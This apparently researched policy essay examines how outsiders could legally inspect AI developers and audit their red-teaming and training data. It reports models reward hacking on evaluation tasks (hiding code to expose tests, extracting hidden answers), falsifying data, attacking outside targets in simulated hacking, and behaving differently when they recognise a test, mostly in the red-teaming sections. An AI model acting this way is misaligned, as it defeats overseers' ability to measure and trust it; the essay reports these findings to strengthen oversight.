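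Resident inspectors have a better case for an exemption. A warrant sets the limits of a particular search, so it hardly suits someone who works at the company every day and sits in on its meetings. The lobster ruling may help because it allowed continuous monitoring, but critics object to it for the same reason. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could copy it to impose tracking without a judge's approval or an end date. An AI law would be easier to defend in court if it fixed how many inspectors each company must admit and which meetings and systems were open to them. Los Angeles lost partly because its rule let officers choose which hotels to search, and when.

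An inspection law could also work without the exemption. Under *Patel*, an inspector can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form that requires no probable cause. A company that objects can ask a neutral official, such as an administrative law judge, to cancel it before any penalty applies. The Second Circuit restated this rule in *Hudson Shore Associates Ltd. P'ship v. New York* (2025). The Supreme Court also said in *Patel* that officers who suspect tampering can guard the records until the hearing. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a ban on deleting logs. In most cases, this process would only delay the inspection.

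Inspectors enforcing New York's RAISE Act might need warrants even if federal inspectors did not, because the state's courts rejected the exemption for closely regulated industries under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). The law is not entirely settled, since an appeals ruling has let New York City's sheriff resume warrantless searches of hemp shops, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches*.

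Under both the EU's competition law and its Digital Services Act, by contrast, the European Commission orders inspections by its own decision, and it needs a judge's approval beforehand only where national law requires it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. It can challenge the decision in court, but it must usually let the inspectors in first. But the EU's courts expect the Commission to have reasonable grounds for suspicion before it sends competition inspectors, and to state what the inspectors are looking for. Routine inspections of companies that nobody suspects, which *Barlow's* allows with a warrant, would need a separate legal basis in the EU.

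### When looking at a secret becomes taking it

A developer's files contain its training methods and other information that competitors would want. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress then allowed the agency to publish much of this data and use it to assess rivals' products.

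The Court's answer depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the statute let companies mark material as a trade secret and guaranteed its confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking. From October 1978, the statute gave companies notice that the agency might disclose their data. The Court found no taking for data submitted in that period, because Monsanto had submitted it anyway in return for the right to sell pesticides. It also found no taking for data submitted before October 1972, when the statute made no promise either way, partly because pesticides had long been a matter of public concern and regulation. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the pre-1972 data and thought publishing it would be a taking.

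Monsanto also could not stop the agency. If a taking occurred, the company's remedy was to claim compensation.

An inspector who reads a training method and keeps it confidential probably does not take the company's property, because the Supreme Court reasoned that a secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. A taking becomes more likely if officials publish the secret or use it to benefit others. If inspectors learned that one company had an unusually good way of catching agents that evade monitoring, and the government then required every developer to adopt it, the public would benefit, but the company could argue that the EPA had done the same with Monsanto's data.

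Congress could reduce that risk by stating in advance what inspectors may use and publish. Such notice would protect the government less than it protected the EPA, because Monsanto had handed over its data in exchange for a registration, while a compulsory inspection gives the developer nothing in return. AI also lacks the long history of regulation that weakened Monsanto's claim, which matters most for records companies made before the law existed.

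### When a private auditor acts for the state

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, but it may also cover the private auditors in the American AI bills. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways gave their workers under federal rules. Some of the rules only permitted the tests, but the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and reserved a right to the results. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, even without a warrant.

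By that standard, a licensed organisation under the FRONTIER Act would probably count as an agent of the state, since the government would license it, compel the developer to admit it and receive its reports. However, an auditor that a developer hires under the White House accord probably would not. This is less certain than *Skinner* suggests, because courts have mostly treated FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, as a private actor even when it demands records.

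METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, so their position is closer to that of employees. In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court said that employees may report what they see at work and that the government may use it, but this gives inspectors no right to enter and look for themselves. The position of METR's staff would change if officials began telling METR what to look for. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposed something close to this before the November 2026 midterms. Under his proposal, independent evaluators would work inside every leading developer. After an incident, the White House would phone the developer and tell it to let the evaluators investigate. Officials could also ask the evaluators to check whether a company was keeping to its safety framework. Leicht wants outsiders in this role partly to keep some separation between government and business, but evaluators who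 took on tasks from the White House would legally lose much of that separation.

An audit would not be unlawful just because the auditor was acting as an agent of the state. The company would have the same protections it has against a government inspector, including a defined scope and usually a chance to object before it faces a penalty. A bill could include these protections.

### Whether publishing results is compelled speech

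The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. Courts generally give the government more room when a law requires plain facts about the company's own product. In August 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a New York City law that made DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. The law covered information about customers as well as the companies' services, according to Insurance Journal's *NYC Law on Sharing Food Delivery Apps' Data Unconstitutional, Appeals Court Rules* (2026). The judge in the ride-hailing case found that reporting trip data to the city was not compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). Another appeals court, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they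 defined terms such as hate speech, because it forced them to take positions on contested subjects.

A developer would therefore struggle to object to publishing its test scores or the fact that it had missed its own deadline. It would have a stronger objection if the law made it declare that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, because that is a judgement experts disagree about. The simplest solution is for the auditor or the government to publish the findings under its own name, so the developer does not have to say anything.

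### Licences, contracts and consent

Congress could also create a licence requirement for training the most powerful models and make inspection a condition of the licence. *Monsanto* supports this approach because the Court accepted that a company can give up some secrecy in return for permission to sell. But a licence does not settle the Fourth Amendment question. Kansas requires licensed kennels to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, and one owner sued. The Tenth Circuit (2024) told the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated and whether warrantless inspections of it were reasonable. It also revived the claim that a state may not make a licence conditional on giving up Fourth Amendment rights, according to Animallaw.info. An AI licence would face the same arguments.

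A procurement contract raises fewer constitutional problems. When the government buys AI services, it can make access one of the terms. But a developer can decline the contract, and a contract for a finished product gives officials little claim to access an internal prototype such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. Leicht also suggests giving contracts to the evaluators, which would provide them with money and official standing but no right to enter a developer's offices.

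Consent is the simplest route, and American access to frontier developers has relied on it so far. *Patel* does not restrict it, because a business can always agree to a search. But the company can narrow or withdraw its consent, and the consent must be voluntary. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected consent that a homeowner gave only after police said they had a warrant.

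It is hard to know how voluntary an AI company's consent is. Leicht describes a system in which the White House says what it wants and developers are too cautious to find out what happens if they refuse, and calls this "not precisely constitutional". Officials could use export controls on models or the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Consent would probably still be valid if a company gave it to stay on good terms with the president, since companies often try to please governments. But a specific threat to punish a company unless it let inspectors in might well make its consent invalid.

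The courts may never decide the question. Leicht doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would risk a stock market listing by suing. But a developer that gives in to pressure can withdraw access when the pressure eases, and an evaluator who got in through informal pressure would have no legal power to make an engineer hand over a log.

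## Examining the red-teaming

Once an auditor is inside a developer, by consent or under a legal power, the red-teaming is a sensible place to start, because the company's argument for releasing a model relies heavily on it. The public sees only a summary in the system card, the document that developers publish with a new model to report its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) covers attempts to talk the model into forbidden help, simulated hacking, sabotage and evasion of monitoring, and it includes results from outside testers as well as OpenAI's own. An auditor would ask for the material behind a document like this.

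### What the testers looked for

The auditor needs the list of risks and the exact instructions that the company gave its red-teamers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) drew on past exercises and controlled simulations, and found that changing the type of risk named in the instructions altered the results about as much as changing the model did. If testers report few problems with fraud, that may be because nobody asked them to look for it. According to the paper, regulators cannot interpret the headline numbers without knowing the instructions, or at least a description of them where the exact wording might help an attacker.

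A small change in a test's instructions can greatly change its results. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. The model sometimes attacked outside targets, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company could publish only the lower figure without lying.

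The auditor should also check where the testers stopped. Exercises usually end as soon as the model produces something harmful, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so nobody learns whether a person could use it. Few reports compare the result with what the same person could do with a web search.

### Which version, and for how long

A developer produces many versions of a model during training, and the one it tests may not be the one it sells. If the developer reports only tests run with the product's filters on, the model will look less dangerous than it would be once somebody got around them. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual guardrails.

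Outside testers have often had very little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra, with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read for two of them. It received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build software around the model or repeat failed runs, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

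An auditor can record the staff hours, computing budget and query limits for each team that tested the model, including the company's own. If the in-house team had two months and the outsiders had three days, the outsiders' failure to find problems adds little evidence that the model is safe. But longer access can delay a release, and the model may change in the meantime.

### What the transcripts add to the score

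METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates why an auditor should read the raw transcripts. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates how long a task, measured in hours of skilled human work, the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one case it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

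METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Someone with only a score sheet would have seen one number and no sign of the problem. An auditor therefore needs the transcripts and the scoring rule, and should find out whether the company chose the rule before or after seeing the results.

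### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose red-teamers try 300 times to make a model help steal data, and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower at higher failure rates. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts without a failure.

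Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 clean runs to rule out a 1% failure rate, 2,995 to rule out one in 1,000 and 299,572 to rule out one in 100,000. The 299-run test is good enough for many harms but gives a weak guarantee against the worst ones. A model that gave useful help with a weapon once in every 1,000 requests would still pass it about three times in four. Kaur argues that beyond some point developers should stop building bigger tests and rely on other kinds of evidence.

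The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they seldom are. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts from each template and ρ measures how alike the responses to them are. With 30 templates of ten prompts each and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur counts a hundred messages from a human red-teamer, each building on the last reply, as one trial.

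Published reports rarely allow a reader to do this arithmetic. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model, gave four failures in 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of the responses were harmful, though it presumably had the figure. That rate is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

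### The runs that never reach the report

A test result can also mislead if the company ran the test several times and reported only one run. Suppose an unsafe model passes a test 30% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), and with ten runs it is 97%. If the company files only a passing run, the auditor sees a clean result from an unsafe model. If the auditor sees all five runs and requires the model to pass each of them, the same model is approved only about once in 400 times.

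A developer can end up keeping only its flattering test results without anyone being dishonest. Engineers repeat tests for good reasons, such as a crash or a badly configured tool. On 22 September, OpenAI revised some of Astra's published scores on health questions because of a misconfiguration. But people look harder for a fault when the result is unwelcome, and after a few rounds the runs that remain are the flattering ones. So the auditor needs every run, including abandoned ones, with the reason for each repeat. The auditor can check that the set is complete by comparing it with the computing logs, since a run uses processors whether or not anybody keeps the result.

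Kaur recommends that developers register their red-teaming plans in advance, as medical researchers do for drug trials. The plans would include the risks, the sampling method and the decision rule. Registration would make missing runs easier to spot, but only if someone has the right to compare the plan with the developer's files.

### What the company decided

The auditor should follow test results through to the decisions they inform. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra so often suspected a test and the testing window was so short.

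OpenAI published that warning, but its overview of the release still described Astra as better aligned than Sol. It had other evidence, including a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks in which monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the section on the limits of its alignment tests and noted that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability. An auditor with access to the minutes and messages could find out whether the people who approved the release had seen Apollo's warning, and whether anyone had argued for waiting.

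In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes a "holistic review" of how a company gets from its evidence to its conclusion. The paper lists mistakes for reviewers to look for, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or dismissing data that don't support the conclusion.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

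An auditor may want to test the model directly as well as read the company's records. How much the tests can establish depends on the depth of access. With black-box access, which sometimes includes the model's written reasoning, an auditor can prove that the model is able to give a harmful answer by getting one, but even a thousand harmless answers prove much less, because nobody can try every prompt and the result depends on the tester's skill. Black-box methods are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

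Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model arrives at its answers. The auditor may see the probability the model gave to each word, and so estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. The auditor may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen data. This can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed, giving a better idea of the worst the model could do.

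With white-box access, an auditor can read and change a model's internal states, and look in them for signs that the model treats a situation as a test or its own statement as false. Auditors have to interpret these signs with methods that are still new, so even white-box access cannot certify what a model would do in every situation. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026, before Anthropic's arrangement with METR, that no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. Deeper access also creates security risks for the developer.

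The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) and match each to a standard that the Code uses.

| Level | Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Black-box, including raw reasoning, versions without refusal training, and filters on or off | The company's statements about its results | At least 20 business days |
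| AL2 | State of the art | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and word probabilities | Detailed description of methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | More innovative | White-box | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability and AL3 for step changes. They think frontier developers could provide AL2 now. They accept that others may read the Code differently, and the European Commission has not adopted the scheme.

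The weakness for an auditor is that evaluators get full transcripts only at AL3. At the two lower levels, they get only the company's own description of its tests, so they could not find out if it ran a test five times and reported one run. Transcripts can be sensitive, especially on biology, but a company can share them without giving access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, and a sensible mix for an audit would be AL3 records with AL1 or AL2 access to the model.

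### What deeper access buys

Extra access helps auditors more with some questions than with others. In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by running the same audits repeatedly with different resources. They varied the number of queries and the level of access, which ranged from a model's final answer, to the probabilities behind it, to successive internal layers. They also varied computing power, measured by the size of the small neural network, or probe, that they trained to act as the auditor. The paper maps which combinations gave equally good results in three cases. These results don't establish a general rule, and a better auditing method might do more with the same resources.

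In the first case, the probe estimated how differently each of 1,650 small models that the researchers had trained treated two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, because an auditor can work out the difference in treatment from enough of the model's answers.

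Access mattered much more when the developer was the one cheating. In tests on 1,500 small models, the researchers had the developer sometimes return the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They scored the probe by the chance that it rated a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the final answer, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08, access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added another 0.05.

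The third case was closest to a safety audit. The probe had to spot lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. It averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But these lies were the kind the probe had trained on. With full access and the most data, its average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new kinds of lies, and for one kind it did no better than guessing on two of the models. Extra data often made results on new kinds of lies worse, and extra access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples.

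Goyal and colleagues conclude that the resources are partly interchangeable, so an auditor whom a company refuses deep access might ask for more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues think different kinds of access can't replace each other, since some flaws stay very hard to find from outside however much paperwork the evaluator has. Judging by the numbers, the answer seems to depend on what the auditor is trying to learn. More queries are a reasonable substitute for deep access when the auditor wants to know how often a model gives a certain answer, but a poor one when the auditor doubts that the answers are genuine.

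Two of the study's three cases used tiny models with five inputs, and some of the charts plot the best of 64 runs for each setting, though the text also gives averages. The study also did not vary access to logs and internal documents, which Goyal and colleagues name as a possible extension. For red-teaming, logs and documents may be more useful than either queries or access to internal layers.

### When the model recognises the test

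A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale from 0.5 to 1, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest commercial model scored highest in its family.

If the model recognised the test in all 300 clean runs, the runs measure how often it fails when it recognises a test. Repeating them hardly helps, because a model with a fixed way of behaving in tests will behave the same way each time.

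An experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3 gives direct evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. When researchers removed passages in the model's written reasoning where it suspected a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion can also have the opposite effect. In one episode, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to go ahead with a hazardous pour, and poured.

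Astra's simulated attacks raise the same doubt. The model often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and if it attacked only when it correctly suspected a simulation, the test overstated the danger. The institute was unwilling to assume this, because other companies' models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones in earlier incidents. An auditor cannot just add a safety margin to the results, because they may either overstate or understate the danger.

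Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough either. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of runs, down from 11.0%. An auditor who counted only the remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its Mythos 5 model had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

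Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) builds on findings like these. It argues that evaluators should assume that test awareness is always present and always affects black-box results, at least in tests for deception and other behaviour that could lead to people losing control of an AI system. It recommends that evaluators have, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning, its internal states, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's internal sense of being in a test, the paper argues, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. It also argues that they should get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they do not need it.

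The case for examining models' internal states is good. When Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model expressed such awareness 0.8% of the time. But Apollo sells this kind of testing and would benefit from the rule it proposes, and the evidence from internal states came from developers' own work. The November paper's poor results on unfamiliar lies are also a reason not to expect too much of internal probes. Equal access for insiders and outsiders is the most practical of Apollo's demands, because an auditor could check it against the company's test records without deciding how much access is enough.

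An auditor needs the complete raw reasoning from every run, not just summaries, to judge how far test awareness has weakened a result. In *SayDo*, the reasoning summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of awareness, which could mean that the model suspected nothing or that the summaries left it out. With the full text, the auditor can compare failure rates between runs where the model mentioned a test and runs where it did not. OpenAI made a similar comparison for Astra, which expressed awareness in 9.6% of its simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. In tasks where neither model expressed awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is encouraging, but it cannot rule out unspoken awareness.

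Training records matter too. If a company penalised the model for writing about tests or revealing bad intentions, a clean transcript may only mean that the model has learned not to mention them. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol in this way. But it warned that testing before release cannot establish whether later models are just getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. The auditor should also have records from earlier models. Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5, an older model than Sol, because it never had access to Sol's reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that developers publish a measure of how recognisable each test is beside its result, which would at least warn readers which scores to distrust.

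### Whether outsiders would only repeat the company's work

A developer might say that all of this would produce a worse copy of tests it has already run. Its staff have worked with the model for months and are probably better at drawing out what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that few people combine this skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Repeating a test properly also requires a nearly identical model, the original prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of time and computing power. Worse, if a weak tester finds no problems, people may take the result for independent confirmation and be reassured.

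The last point is serious, but an auditor can measure the testers' skill. Kaur suggests first trying the same method on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. If the team then fails to break the new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A standard list of prompts would need about 4,400 runs without a failure to provide as much evidence, if a dangerous model failed once in 1,000 runs and a safe one half as often. If the team breaks dangerous and safe models equally often, its failure to break the new one is no evidence either way. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable models but almost never publish how their testers did against them.

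Much of the audit does not involve repeating tests. By going through the computing logs, auditors without hacking skills can find out that a company ran a test five times and kept only one run. The Frontier Model Forum's own report finds that repeating a test often uncovers mistakes in the original, such as coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change with a slight rewording of the prompt. Outsiders can also bring new tests, as the UK institute did when it built its supply-chain exercise for Astra.

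The objection is strongest for specialised dangers such as biological weapons, where the company may employ many of the few people who can run a good test. In those cases the auditor could choose the prompts and the number of runs, have the company's experts carry out the tests, and keep a copy of every transcript.

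## Examining how training data was collected

A model can pass a test because it saw the questions during training, and its transcripts may not show this. To rule this out, an auditor has to examine the training data. That data also largely determines what a model knows about making weapons and whose private details it might repeat. Goyal and colleagues describe an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective in the model, while a team that could only query it did not.

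### What an auditor would look for

Developers download web pages with programs called crawlers, license archives, and reuse what people type into their products. They also make public promises about what they leave out. In a submission to the US Copyright Office, OpenAI (2024) said that it excluded sites known for infringing intellectual property, such as those on the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets", and domains that copyright owners had flagged. An auditor could search the crawl logs for the sites on that list. Reading the filter code alone would not be enough, because the filter may never have run on the version of the data used to train the model.

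Contracts show what a company may do with data it paid for. Microsoft has agreed to hand over its agreements since 2019 that let it or OpenAI train language models on text, according to *Mag Judge Illman order re Microsoft discovery*, by the California magistrate judge Illman (2025). But contracts cannot show how staff obtained data that nobody sold them. Court filings made public in September 2026 quote OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replying "ah nice" when told that employees had found a "hack" around the New York Times paywall, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. The finished dataset would contain the articles but no record of how employees got them, so an auditor also needs staff messages and interviews.

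Checking whether a developer trains on user conversations it said it would exclude is easier than it sounds. OpenAI says that it does not train on business customers' data by default. An auditor could open a business account, type in invented sentences that appear nowhere else, and search later training sets for them. For ordinary users who have opted out of training, the company could match coded account numbers against the training set without anyone reading the chats.

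If a developer says that it filtered out dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, the auditor needs the filter's settings for each training run and samples of what it removed and kept. The auditor also needs the history of the settings, because a strict filter removes ordinary biology too, so staff who want a more capable model have a reason to loosen it.

To find leaked test questions, an auditor can search for long runs of words that appear in both a test and the training data. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's data in 2020, but a bug left some of them in, and the company decided that retraining would cost too much. Word matching misses translated or rephrased questions. It also misses practice tasks that contractors modelled closely on a public test, so the auditor should read the contractors' instructions.

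| Question | Records to ask for | What is hard to establish without them |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Crawl logs, source lists | Whether the company copied sites it says it excludes |
| Did the company have permission? | Licences, purchase contracts, staff messages | What the seller allowed, and how staff got the rest |
| Whose personal data is in it? | Results of detection tools, removal requests | Whether a removal reached the training copy |
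| Did it reuse conversations? | Users' settings with dates, rules for selecting chats | Whether it used a chat after the user opted out |
| Did it remove dangerous material? | Filter code and settings, samples kept and removed | What the model had a chance to learn |
| Did test questions leak? | Overlap searches, crawl dates, contractors' instructions | Whether a high score reflects ability or memory |
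| What has it deleted? | Deletion logs with dates and reasons | Whether the remaining data is complete |

### The power data protection authorities already have

European authorities have had a right to enter a developer's premises since 2018. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national data protection authority audit a company, obtain all the personal data and other information it needs, and get access to the company's premises and equipment. The entry has to follow EU or national procedure, which can include getting a judge's permission. In Britain, which kept the regulation after leaving the EU, the Data Protection Act 2018 sets out the procedure, and failing to cooperate can have serious consequences, according to Slaughter and May's *Knock knock… It’s the ICO!*

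The regulation covers only personal data, but almost any large collection of web pages contains names, contact details and things people have written about their health or politics. An authority could therefore ask for most of the records in the table, and for the developer's legal basis for using the data. Developers commonly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their reasons against the rights of the people in the data, and an authority can ask to see how they did this.

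Authorities have made more visible use of their other powers. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train models. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. In August 2024 Ireland's authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts. Neither authority is known to have examined the training data.

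A privacy official from Dublin or Rome has no right to enter a building in San Francisco. The GDPR is also meant to protect personal data, so an official who came across instructions for making a nerve agent would have little power under it to do anything about them.

### Inspections in the copyright suits

Lawsuits have given outsiders more access to training data. In September 2024, lawyers for Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay, three authors suing OpenAI, agreed terms for inspecting the company's training data. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view that data. The lawyers could see it only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to show identification, sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave their electronics outside. They might be allowed to take notes, but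 they could not copy any of the data. A magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The Southern District of New York's *Stipulated order re training date inspection protocol* (2025) set similar rules for Microsoft's data, and let inspectors take their notes away each day after copying them under supervision.

The New York Times and the Daily News began searching OpenAI's data that October. OpenAI had put several hundred terabytes of text on a dedicated system for plaintiffs to search, and by the start of November the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days there. Filing together as the News Plaintiffs, the newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said that OpenAI had shut down searches they had started. OpenAI replied that their malformed searches had overwhelmed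 the file system, and that the disruptions stopped once the newspapers managed their computing resources better. It also said that they had asked it to install software that did not exist. Despite the disruptions, the newspapers found millions of their works in the data.

On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased one of the two virtual machines that the newspapers were using, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. The newspapers' legal teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI denies that any data was lost. According to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times had asked for a change to the machine, which wiped the folders on a temporary drive that the newspapers were wrongly using for storage, and the newspapers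 only had to run the searches again. Whichever account is right, the newspapers were keeping their results on a machine that OpenAI controlled. An auditor should have storage that the company cannot alter.

The newspapers now think much of this work was unnecessary. OpenAI had told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching the training data efficiently. In a motion for sanctions in July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had been searching its training data and ChatGPT logs for their articles since before the first of them sued. They say they got the facts only in April 2026, when the court made OpenAI's witness testify a second time, six weeks after the deadline for gathering evidence. Much of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion. OpenAI accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news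 outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

If the allegation is true, one conversation with the right engineer could have saved months. An auditor with access to staff should first ask which searches the company has already run and get the answer in writing.

The newspapers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, so they asked for 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million. OpenAI resisted handing those over until the court ordered it to, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). By then OpenAI had produced the sample, but an AI tool had first made over 19 billion redactions in it. The court put this at more than 1,000 per conversation and called the material "unusable".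 The newspapers say OpenAI had also replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it kept deleting logs, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. An auditor should therefore copy a sample as soon as it is drawn.

### Data that no longer exists

OpenAI trained some of its early models on the datasets Books1 and Books2. Plaintiffs in the copyright suits want to know about them because OpenAI had used books from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online library of pirated works. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that it had removed both datasets in July 2022, that GPT-3.5 was the last model trained on LibGen books, and that no model available at the time of the letter had been trained on them. Outsiders can no longer check these claims by searching the datasets.

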